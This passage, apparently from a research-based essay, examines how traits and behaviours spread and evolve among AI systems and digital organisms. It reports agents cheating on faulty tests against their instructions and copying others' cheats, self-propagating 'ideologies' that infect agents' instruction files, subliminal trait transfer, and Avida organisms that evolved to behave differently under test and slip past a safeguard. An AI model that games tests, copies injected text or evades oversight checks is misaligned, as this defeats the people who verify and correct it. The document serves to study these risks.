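All three processes pass traits from parents to offspring. AI systems can also acquire traits from systems that are not their parents, as bacteria acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria. A trait can then spread even if the systems that have it make no additional copies of themselves. Two lines of experiments show how this could happen, one through model weights and the other through shared records of work.

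#### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a language model can acquire a trait by training on another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models, in four steps:

- They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
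- They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and kept 10,000.
- They fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same base model, on these numbers without the instruction about the animal.
- They put 50 questions about its preferences to the student, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each.

In one case the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. But the student had trained with a standing instruction that introduced it as Qwen, and when the researchers removed that instruction for the test, it named wolves in only 12.9% of answers. The effect's strength also varied with the size of the adapter that stored the changes, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of training with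 adapters.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student model can acquire a love of cats from numbers that a teacher model produced. The instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which means the same thing if the student is a copy of the same model. A different model represents concepts differently, so the hidden signal should be of little use to it. Consistent with this, the directions that Blank and colleagues extracted from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers produced by another model, Qwen.

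A larger set of experiments has since shown that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students under different settings and compared them with control students that had learned from an unbiased model. When teacher and student shared a base model from the Pythia family, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When one came from Pythia and the other from OLMo, which has a different architecture, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. That was still 774 students, and chance would rarely produce more than 229.

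Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so adapters cannot fully explain it. However, their strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students' general language ability suffered. Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use it to pass abilities from one model to another.

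*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the research beyond text and describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the student's adapter, without access to the training data. This could help because filtering out every mention of an animal does not stop the trait from transferring.

Whether this is horizontal transfer depends on what counts as a parent. In the basic experiment, teacher and student are copies of the same base model, which makes them siblings and the transfer horizontal. But *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a form of reproduction. Under that classification, the teacher is a parent and the student has inherited the trait from it, although nobody chose to pass it on.

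#### Cheating among agents

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other without any change to their weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions prohibited getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

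When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer marked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

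These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models differed. With GPT-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record was honest and 86% when it contained one accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and none of the work was marked as accepted. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

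The team experiments are better evidence of copying than the networks, because agents in the networks were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours in later rounds. Some agents also cheated without copying. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had seen no cheat. Agents that did copy a cheat copied the idea rather than the text. In the experiment where Vaid checked this, every cheater wrote its own code.

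### How long the differences last

For selection to build one improvement on another, a trait must survive long enough to affect how many successors its bearers leave. The error threshold gives a rough way to compare carriers. If the trait is treated as a single unit, selection can preserve it only if σ*Q* is greater than 1, where *Q* is the chance that a successor still has the trait and σ is the number of successors its bearers leave relative to their rivals. Bearers must leave about 1% more successors than their rivals if *Q* is 0.99, and more than five times as many if *Q* is 0.2.

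Weights easily pass this test, since exact copying preserves a difference until somebody trains the model again. Differences accumulate only if people build on altered models instead of going back to the original. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the family descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations, but only two of the original's 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own. A difference in weights can also persist without showing, as the preference for wolves did when the usual instruction was missing, and selection cannot act on a trait while it has no effect.

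Memories passed on much less in Vaid's experiments. Some agents saw an accepted cheat on one problem and then received a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The difference fell from 38 points to 7, which would put *Q* at about 0.2, though a gap of 7 points could be due to chance. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

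Notes can last longer if they remain useful. In Anthropic's installation experiments, notes from failed attempts helped later agents over several generations, probably because those agents were trying to do the same job. A cheat for one faulty test is useless on the next problem, although the general idea of cheating might help.

Prompts can persist for many generations, depending on how agents copy them. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with a chain of agents, each with an instruction file and a memory file. The agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all record of the conversation except what they had written in their files. The researchers infected the first agent with an ideology and followed its spread for up to ten steps. An agent counted as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if this was no longer the original ideology.

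In some chains the ideology faded while the infection kept spreading just as well. A message about American dominance turned into one about agents' dependence on a type of processor and operating system. Each agent had retold the message in its own words and blended it with its existing instructions, so the error rate was high. Selection preserved only the tendency to pass something on, because that was all it acted on.

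The ideologies that survived mostly intact often came with an order to copy the text word for word. Such a text works like the description in von Neumann's machine, because agents both follow it and copy it. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to overwrite its instruction file with the text, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often and tended to save the text in separate files. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to these ideologies.

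Text that agents copy word for word is therefore durable enough for selection to improve it, and a language model can easily vary it. But in these experiments, the improvements came before the ideas spread on their own, when the researchers scored the prompts and chose which ones to develop further.

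## Open-ended evolution: what keeps adaptation going

A population that meets Lewontin's three conditions can adapt, but it won't necessarily keep adapting. Most artificial populations improve for a while and then stall. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) treats variation, heredity and selection as enough only for a limited kind of evolution. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new adaptations instead of settling into a final state. If AI systems began to evolve outside human control, a population that stalled might become only slightly better at spreading, while one that kept adapting could gain abilities nobody foresaw.

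### Why adaptation stalls

Suppose the installation note from the earlier example has 20 independent wording choices, each with a better and a worse option, and starts with the worse option for all of them. Each edit switches one choice at random, and selection keeps it only if it helps. The first edit is certain to help, but the last improvement takes an average of 20 tries. On average, the first ten improvements take about 13 tries in total and the other ten about 59. After that, no edit can help. Copying, inheritance and selection all still work, but selection can only remove bad edits. With a language model suggesting better edits, the process would only reach this point sooner.

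Adaptation continues only if something keeps supplying new problems or new ways of solving old ones. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016), a report on a workshop in York, describes simulations of protocells, minimal chemical systems designed to reproduce themselves. The protocells evolved only a better metabolic rate, because their environment offered no other way to improve.

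Even a very large set of tasks can stop producing new abilities. AdA, an agent from Google DeepMind, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, and attributes this to limits in both the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

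### Definitions and measures

#### Evolutionary activity

In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, two researchers in artificial life, developed a way to detect continuing adaptation from records of what survives. The researcher first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene, a program or a species. Each component's activity is the number of time steps in which it has existed so far. Some components last a long time by luck, so the researcher also runs a "neutral shadow", a copy of the population with the same rates of birth, death and mutation but with random survival. A component counts as adaptive once its activity exceeds what chance produces in the shadow. Three quantities then describe the population:

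- Diversity: the number of components present.
- Mean activity: the total activity of those components divided by their number.
- New activity: the activity of components that have just passed the threshold for being adaptive, divided by the number of components present.

Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays above zero while diversity or mean activity grows without limit. In the note example, mean activity would keep growing after the last improvement because the best wording would stay in use, but new activity would fall to zero.

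The test's result depends on which components a researcher counts. If evolution produces a new kind of individual, a researcher who counts only the old kind will miss it. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) adds that researchers dispute whether a component that persists is necessarily useful. An artificial world called Geb passes the test, but Taylor and colleagues report that its evolved behaviours become harder and harder to observe.

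#### Hallmarks

Taylor and colleagues concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution, and that researchers should separate its observable signs from the mechanisms that might cause it. They list two main hallmarks:

- Ongoing adaptive novelty, which can mean new adaptations, new kinds of individuals, or improvements in evolvability. It also includes major transitions, in which individuals that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger one, as cells did in animals.
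- Ongoing growth of complexity, either in the most complex individuals or in the interactions between individuals.

The second hallmark concerns the most complex individuals rather than the average. Miconi (2008) notes in *Evolution and Complexity* that confusing the two has made biologists seem to disagree more than they do. Several biologists known for doubting that evolution tends toward complexity do not deny that the most complex organism has become more complex over time.

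A system can show some of the hallmarks trivially. If selection favours longer strings of ones and zeros, the strings keep growing and each increase is a new adaptation. Alastair Channon, who gave this example at the workshop, therefore also requires sustained growth in accumulated adaptive success.

No finite system can evolve without end, so the workshop discussed a weaker test, indefinite scalability. A system passes if, whenever its population reaches a ceiling, giving it more memory or space raises the ceiling. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* that researchers largely agreed on the hallmarks of open-ended evolution but less on what produces them.

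#### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness for any system, whether or not it evolves. The system produces a series of artefacts, which could be organisms, inventions or versions of a program. An observer who has seen the first *t* artefacts uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error of that prediction and E its expected value. The system is open-ended for this observer if its artefacts are both:

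- Novel: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnable: whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later, but one who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artefact. A physics student who knows only Newton's mechanics will find electromagnetism surprising and quantum mechanics more so, but studying each makes the next easier to understand.

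An advantage of the definition is that an experimenter can measure prediction errors. However, whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, and the definition does not include copying, selection or adaptation.

### Four test cases

| System | Evolutionary activity | Hallmarks | Novel and learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of random noise | No | No | No |
| Chess program that trains by self-play | Depends on the components chosen | For a time | For a time, to a human expert |
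| Biosphere | Yes, in the fossil record | Yes | Probably |
| Human technology | Not settled | Yes | Yes, while people can keep up |

#### Random noise

Every frame of random noise on a television is different, so a definition that required only new artefacts would count the noise as open-ended. The activity measures would not, because no pattern persists longer than chance would predict. In Hughes and colleagues' sense, the noise is learnable, because an observer gradually learns how often each brightness occurs, but it isn't novel, because the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the tenth. If somebody kept switching to unrelated channels, the sequence of images could be novel but would not be learnable, because earlier channels would not help to predict the next one.

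A slightly different kind of noise, a number that goes up or down by one at random at every step, does satisfy the definition. After *t* steps, the best prediction for step *T* is the number's current value, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. The error grows with *T*, which makes the number novel, and shrinks with *t*, which makes it learnable, although nothing about the number adapts. A useless trait that drifted at random through an unlimited range would also satisfy the definition. Hughes and colleagues leave it to the observer to choose an error measure that captures what is interesting, but meeting the definition does not show that selection is at work. Showing that still requires a comparison such as the neutral shadow.

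#### A chess program

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues discuss Go, but the same reasoning applies to chess. A human expert finds each new version of such a program novel because it keeps discovering strong moves that professionals would rarely play. The program's play is also learnable, since people can do better against AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, by studying its games. An average player eventually stops learning from the program because its style becomes too strange. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never find its play novel.

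Chess is a finite game, so a program that learns it must eventually stop improving. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, meaning that it meets the definition of open-endedness up to some time horizon. The activity measures are hard to apply because training changes a single program, not a population of competing copies. A researcher would have to count something else, such as the openings the program plays.

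#### The biosphere

Bedau, Packard and colleagues applied the activity measures to families of organisms in the fossil record and classified their evolution as unbounded. They used no neutral shadow, reasoning that a family has to persist for a long time to appear in the record. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* calls the biosphere "effectively open-ended". The Earth is finite and its physics and chemistry have hardly changed in about four billion years, but evolution has shown no clear sign of running out of new forms.

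#### Human technology

Bedau has also looked for open-ended evolution in patents. Some inventions, which Bedau calls "door-opening", make possible a new kind of technology that then diversifies. Hughes and colleagues argue that technology stays learnable because people compress what they know into a form that fits in their collective memory.

Technology is the most relevant case for AI because people make the copies, design the changes and choose what to keep, which shows that an open-ended process can be under human control. AI development is already part of this process. The question for the ecosystem scenario is whether AI systems could continue it without people.

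### Proposed conditions for open-ended evolution

Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions as necessary and left open whether they are sufficient:

- A minimal criterion: an individual must do something nontrivial before it can reproduce, so that the population cannot degenerate into trivial forms. Organisms on Earth have to build and maintain the machinery of reproduction. The first individual must already meet the criterion, or evolution cannot start.
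- New opportunities: new individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as the evolution of trees did for giraffes. A human designer could not think of enough tasks in advance.
- Individual choice: individuals must decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world, because no outside planner could know which opportunities will arise.
- Room for complexity: the way the system encodes individuals must not limit how large or complex they can become.

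They deliberately left out any ranking by merit. Nobody knows in advance which individuals will lead to later discoveries, so a ranking could eliminate the ones that would.

They tested the condition about new opportunities in Chromaria, an artificial world of coloured creatures. Each creature starts at the centre and gets one attempt to plant itself somewhere that matches its colours. If it succeeds, it can reproduce, and its body stays as a possible planting site for others. In the control runs, the creatures could not see each other, so only the original background was available to them.

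Soros and Stanley ran each version five times in each of two worlds, for up to 50,000 reproductions. When the creatures could see each other, they spread across the world and evolved new colours, while the control populations stagnated. The average variance in their positions was 1,273 in one world and 1,579 in the other, compared with 380 and 625 for the controls. This supports the condition, but creatures that can plant on each other have more places to go anyway. The runs also cannot show that diversification would have continued, and Soros and Stanley tested only one of the four conditions.

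Tim Taylor proposes a different list of requirements for open-ended evolution, which includes robust reproduction, the ability to produce offspring more complex than their parents, a path of working intermediate forms, an environment that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals, and something that keeps evolution going. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* adds fission, fusion and cooperation to Lewontin's conditions. Individuals that split, merge and work together can form larger individuals, and selection can then act on these.

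Nathaniel Virgo suggested at the York workshop that evolution might continue for a very long time without changing environments or interactions between species, if there were enough different solutions to find, better ones tended to be more complex, and small steps connected them. This hypothesis conflicts with Soros and Stanley's condition about new opportunities. Chromaria does not show which is right, because its control version offered so few solutions.

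### Do today's agents meet the conditions?

For agents that copied themselves on the open internet, the minimal criterion would be autonomous replication, which is demanding. In experiments so far, no agent has managed it outside a prepared environment, so there is no evidence that an agent capable of starting such a population exists. When people or other agents do the copying, the criterion can be trivial. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the ideologies faded while the infection kept spreading, an example of the degeneration that a minimal criterion is supposed to prevent. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) warns that the criterion's effects are easy to overlook in worlds where nobody has set it explicitly, and the internet is such a world.

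Today's AI systems create some new opportunities for each other. Each new base model allows new adapters, merges and fine-tuned versions, and the spread of OpenClaw made it possible to replicate by copying a few small files. But people built the base models and OpenClaw. In Vaid's experiments, agents did create an opportunity for each other by cheating, but it was limited to one faulty test.

Individual choice is the clearest match. Agents decide which pages to visit and which tools to use, often over many steps. In Anthropic's replication experiments, the agents chose how to pursue a goal that people had set.

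Agents also have room to become more complex, at least in principle, because their instructions, memories and tool code have no fixed maximum length. Model weights are more restrictive, because a model does not grow unless somebody trains a larger one, and larger models need more hardware, as the 15 slow TV boxes showed. An agent could still become more complex by writing more code for the same model to use, but it is unclear how far this could go.

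The evidence is weakest for Taylor's requirement of more complex offspring. In the test with eight machines, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model than itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* finds that most loops in which language models improve themselves without human help plateau quickly. One of its examples is Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. Such a loop does not generate new problems, so we would expect it to plateau, and the plateau is only weak evidence about a population of agents in a changing environment.

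Hughes and colleagues also argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended, because an observer who had learned the dataset would have nothing left to learn from the model. They accept that a model could overcome this limit by combining ideas in its context and checking them against an outside source of evidence. Agents that run experiments and save the results already do this to some extent.

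### Is the complexity threshold more critical than AGI?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest, in a passage Boudry quotes, that AI becoming complex enough to evolve toward still greater complexity may be "a more critical milestone" than AGI. Von Neumann similarly observed that simple automata can only build simpler ones, while sufficiently complex automata can build their equals or better. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall also asked whether there is a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit.

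AI systems could start evolving before they reach general intelligence, since bacteria evolve without it. General intelligence alone wouldn't make a system evolve if only one copy of it existed. Greater capability would still help a system evolve, because a more capable model would be better at installing copies of itself and at designing useful changes.

However, the threshold may depend on the environment as well as the AI system. The protocells needed a richer environment, and AdA would have needed both a richer set of tasks and a larger network. The same agent might keep adapting on the open internet but stop in a sandbox, so there may be no single level of complexity at which open-ended evolution begins.

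Self-replication with inherited changes would not show that an AI system had crossed the threshold. The digital organisms in Tierra had both, and every run eventually reached stasis. Hall similarly argues that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can build another, but it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit.

Crossing the threshold would also make greater complexity possible without making it likely. Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed the major transitions in the history of life and concluded that they could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry now warn of a new major transition involving AI.

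Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that AGI is a poor guide to when AI might begin to evolve. Their claim that the evolutionary threshold is more critical than AGI is harder to support, partly because an AI system could cause great damage without crossing that threshold, as computer worms that never change already do. The best reason to take the claim seriously is that if a population did cross it outside human control, there would be no natural point at which its abilities stopped growing. But Müller and colleagues call AGI arbitrary without giving a sharper boundary for their own milestone.

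### What would locate the threshold

To find the threshold, researchers would need to let agents copy themselves for many generations in a sealed network, without people choosing among them. They would have to vary the agents' capability and the richness of the environment separately, and look for combinations at which adaptation no longer levels off. Channon has developed a test procedure for artificial worlds that covers adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity, as Channon and colleagues describe. For AI agents, the main measurements would be:

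- The share of offspring that can do everything their parents could, including replicate, and the share that can do more.
- The number of new traits per generation that spread further than they would if survival were random.
- Whether gains level off over time.
- Whether more machines, memory or computing power raise the level at which they do.

If a population stalled, researchers would also have to find out in what way. Emily Dolson and colleagues distinguish four possibilities: the population may stop changing, stop producing new strategies, stop producing more complex individuals, or stop becoming more diverse.

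It takes a long time to tell a plateau from slow growth. Richard Lenski's group has bred *E. coli* bacteria in the laboratory for decades and compared two curves for their fitness *w* after *t* generations, relative to the ancestor:

*w* = 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*), which levels off at 1 + *a*,

*w* = (1 + *bt*)ᵃ, which keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

The second curve fits the bacterial data better, but in a short experiment the two can be nearly indistinguishable. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10 in the first curve, and *a* = 0.135 and *b* = 1.9 in the second, both give a fitness of about 1.5 after 10 generations and 1.8 after 40. After 1,000 generations, the first gives 2.0 and the second 2.8. The longest chain of agents in the experiments on inherited notes and ideologies had only ten steps.

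## What experiments with digital organisms show

Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. Researchers have followed them for many generations since about 1990, which nobody has yet done with self-copying AI agents. Digital organisms are much simpler than those agents and have no intelligence, yet they have evolved parasites, defences against parasites and, in one case, a way of passing a test meant to remove them.

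### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to study how life diversifies once replication exists. In Tierra, which Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes, computer memory takes the place of living space and processor time takes the place of energy. The memory, or "soup", had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first organism by hand and put a single copy into the soup. This ancestor had 80 instructions and could only copy itself, which it did in four steps:

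- It found its own beginning and end by searching for short marker patterns, and subtracted one address from the other to get its size.
- It requested a free block of memory of that size.
- It called its copy procedure, which copied the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
- It divided. The offspring became a separate organism with its own processor time, and the parent began the next copy.

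Ray's system gave each organism a short turn on the processor. When the soup was 80% full, the system began removing organisms from the top of a queue ordered roughly by age. Organisms whose instructions caused errors moved up the queue. The system also introduced mutations by flipping one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so about 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring contained a copying error. An organism's fitness depended on how fast it copied itself and how long it avoided removal, not on a score assigned by a program.

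An organism could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run other organisms' code, which made parasites possible. In the ancestor, the marker for the copy procedure differed by one bit from the marker for the end of the program. When a mutation flipped that bit, the organism calculated its size as 45 instead of 80 and copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no copy procedure, but it could run a neighbour's. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and other types followed.

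| Organism | Instructions | How it copied itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copy procedure |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copy procedure |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own, while parasites nearby died out |
| Parasite that overcame resistance | 51 | With a neighbour's, even among resistant hosts |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own, and with the processor time of parasites |
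| Social organism | 61 | Only next to similar organisms |
| Cheat | 27 | By intercepting control as it passed between social organisms |

The hyper-parasite kept control of any parasite that used its copy procedure. It loaded its own location and size into the parasite's processor, which then made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Ray found that some of these relatives relied on each other to find the start of their own code, which allowed them to be smaller, and that the cheats then invaded.

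Resistance was difficult to overcome. Ray tested 15 different parasites with 51 instructions against a resistant host, and only one could persist.

The first parasite could do less than the ancestor but was fitter in a soup that favoured small organisms. The OpenClaw agents discussed earlier would have a similar advantage, because they would rely on somebody else for most of their machinery. They would also share the weakness of Tierra's parasites, which died off when hosts became scarce because they could not find a copy procedure. The hosts then recovered.

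Parasites also helped preserve diversity. Ray started a soup with hosts of 20 different sizes and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes remained. When Ray repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions and gave neither small nor large organisms an advantage. Organisms stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then grew to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Two populations died out soon after their dominant organisms grew beyond that range. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, and suspected that the organisms could no longer copy themselves accurately. The error threshold would explain this, since an organism of 1,400 instructions would have had about 0.6 to 1.4 copying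 errors per offspring.

### Avida and the evolution of a complex ability

Parasites evolved in Tierra by losing instructions and using those of other organisms. Researchers used Avida, a later system that rewards organisms for doing calculations, to test whether random mutation can also build a complex ability. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written organism. It needed 15 of its 50 instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing.

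Organisms that performed any of nine logic functions received more processor time and so copied themselves faster. The two simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit numbers and returns a 1 wherever their bits agree. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise returns 1. An organism has to combine at least five NAND operations to perform EQU, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

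After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in all 36 possible combinations, and ran ten populations under each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and at least once under every set of rewards, so no single function or pair of functions was essential. But when only EQU earned a reward, none of 50 populations evolved it. These populations had tried more variants on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million), but they lacked selection to preserve the parts from which EQU could be built.

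In one population, the researchers traced every mutation on the path to EQU, which appeared at the 111th step. The mutation just before it disabled a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Reversing that mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU removed the ability. A rule that eliminated every variant worse than its parent would therefore have blocked this path.

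The same organism needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, but it was only one mutation away from a parent that couldn't perform the function. Almost all the parts had evolved earlier, many for other functions. Testing the parent for EQU would not have shown how close it was to evolving the function.

Avida lies between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Its organisms copy themselves, but in these experiments people decided which abilities to reward and by how much.

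### Parasites as a source of new problems

Digital organisms can also evolve EQU without a designer's graded rewards. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues gave Avida organisms no greater reward for harder functions and added parasites to half of the populations. An organism had to perform at least one function to obtain resources. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions, and then took 80% of the host's processor time. All populations started with hosts that could perform only NOT, one of the simplest functions.

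EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

A host could escape infection by switching to a function that its parasites lacked. But parasites often kept the ability to perform four or five functions, including ones that hosts had abandoned. Hosts could then escape only by evolving a new function, which was usually harder, instead of cycling endlessly between a few simple ones. To check this explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran a version in which only one host or parasite mutant survived each step, which removed most of the parasites' advantage in keeping old functions. In this version, hosts became no more complex than they did without parasites.

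Two further treatments tested whether the parasites had to keep evolving. In one, the researchers took the parasites from the midpoint of an earlier run and held their mix constant. In the other, they replayed the changes in an earlier parasite population, which could not respond to the new hosts. In both treatments, hosts became more complex than those that evolved without parasites, but less complex than those that coevolved with parasites that could respond to them. Part of the added complexity therefore came from hosts and parasites responding to each other.

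This is good evidence that opponents can supply the new problems that open-ended evolution needs, without anyone designing them. It does not show how long they could keep doing so, because the hosts had only nine functions to evolve, and none was harder than EQU.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, saw selection defeat an experimenter's safeguard. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes the case.

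Ofria was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They could become more robust to harmful mutations, but they could also copy themselves faster by performing rewarded tasks. To study robustness alone, Ofria tried to block every mutation that increased the speed of copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant into a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and returned the others to the population.

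Copying rates stayed constant at first, as intended, and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. They seemed unable to reproduce in the test, so the system allowed them back into the population, where the inputs were different and they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

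The test had selected for this behaviour. It deleted mutants that copied themselves faster during the test but spared faster mutants that happened to stop copying there. These survivors then left more offspring than the rest of the population. Organisms in Avida already read and process numbers, so a mutation could make their behaviour depend on which numbers they received.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one, so organisms could no longer use the inputs to distinguish the two. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and surviving. This benefits a lineage overall, because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred. If the survivors left 10% more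 offspring per generation, they would make up for the loss of the other half in just over seven generations, provided no new mutation led to another test.

Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer relying on a separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The organisms' behaviour was deceptive in a functional sense. Their behaviour in the test gave a false picture of how they behaved elsewhere, and it spread for that reason. This required no intention, no idea of a tester and no intelligence. But the account is an anecdote, one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues selected from 90 submissions because they were surprising. They do not report how many of Ofria's populations evolved the behaviour or how long it took, so the case shows that selection can produce such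 behaviour but not how often it will.

Many of the other stories involve a badly chosen measure of success. When GenProg, which repairs software by evolving it, had to fix a faulty sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. This version passed the test because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave it and its competitors perfect marks. Unlike these candidates, which were selected for high scores, Ofria's organisms survived by doing badly on a test that eliminated those that did well.

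### Replicators from random programs

Ray and Lenski began with organisms that could already copy themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether replicators would arise without a designer. They filled a soup with 131,072 random 64-byte strings and treated each as a program in BFF, a language with ten instructions. The system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again, without scoring or rewarding any program. Because the instructions could overwrite any part of the joined string, each program could alter itself and its partner.

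Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Only three takeovers occurred in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds, so few soups contained a successful replicator from the beginning. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

Two of the researchers have since revised this conclusion with colleagues at Google. The original study could recognise a replicator only after it had spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for individual programs and counted how many the system had to examine before the first replicator appeared:

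- Programs that interacted: about 5 million.
- Uniformly random programs: 29 million.
- Random programs in which half the bytes were instructions: 450,000.
- The same, with a byte that helps align the copy added to the instructions: 94,000.

Interaction between programs is therefore no better at finding replicators than a well-chosen random search. Replicators still need interaction to spread, since they do so by overwriting other programs. The comparison slightly favors random search, because the researchers used their knowledge of the programming language to choose the best mix of bytes.

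The finding also fits earlier work. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza found self-replicating programs by random search in the programming language Lisp. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the finding with the work of Nils Barricelli, in which self-replicating structures also emerged from simple interacting elements.

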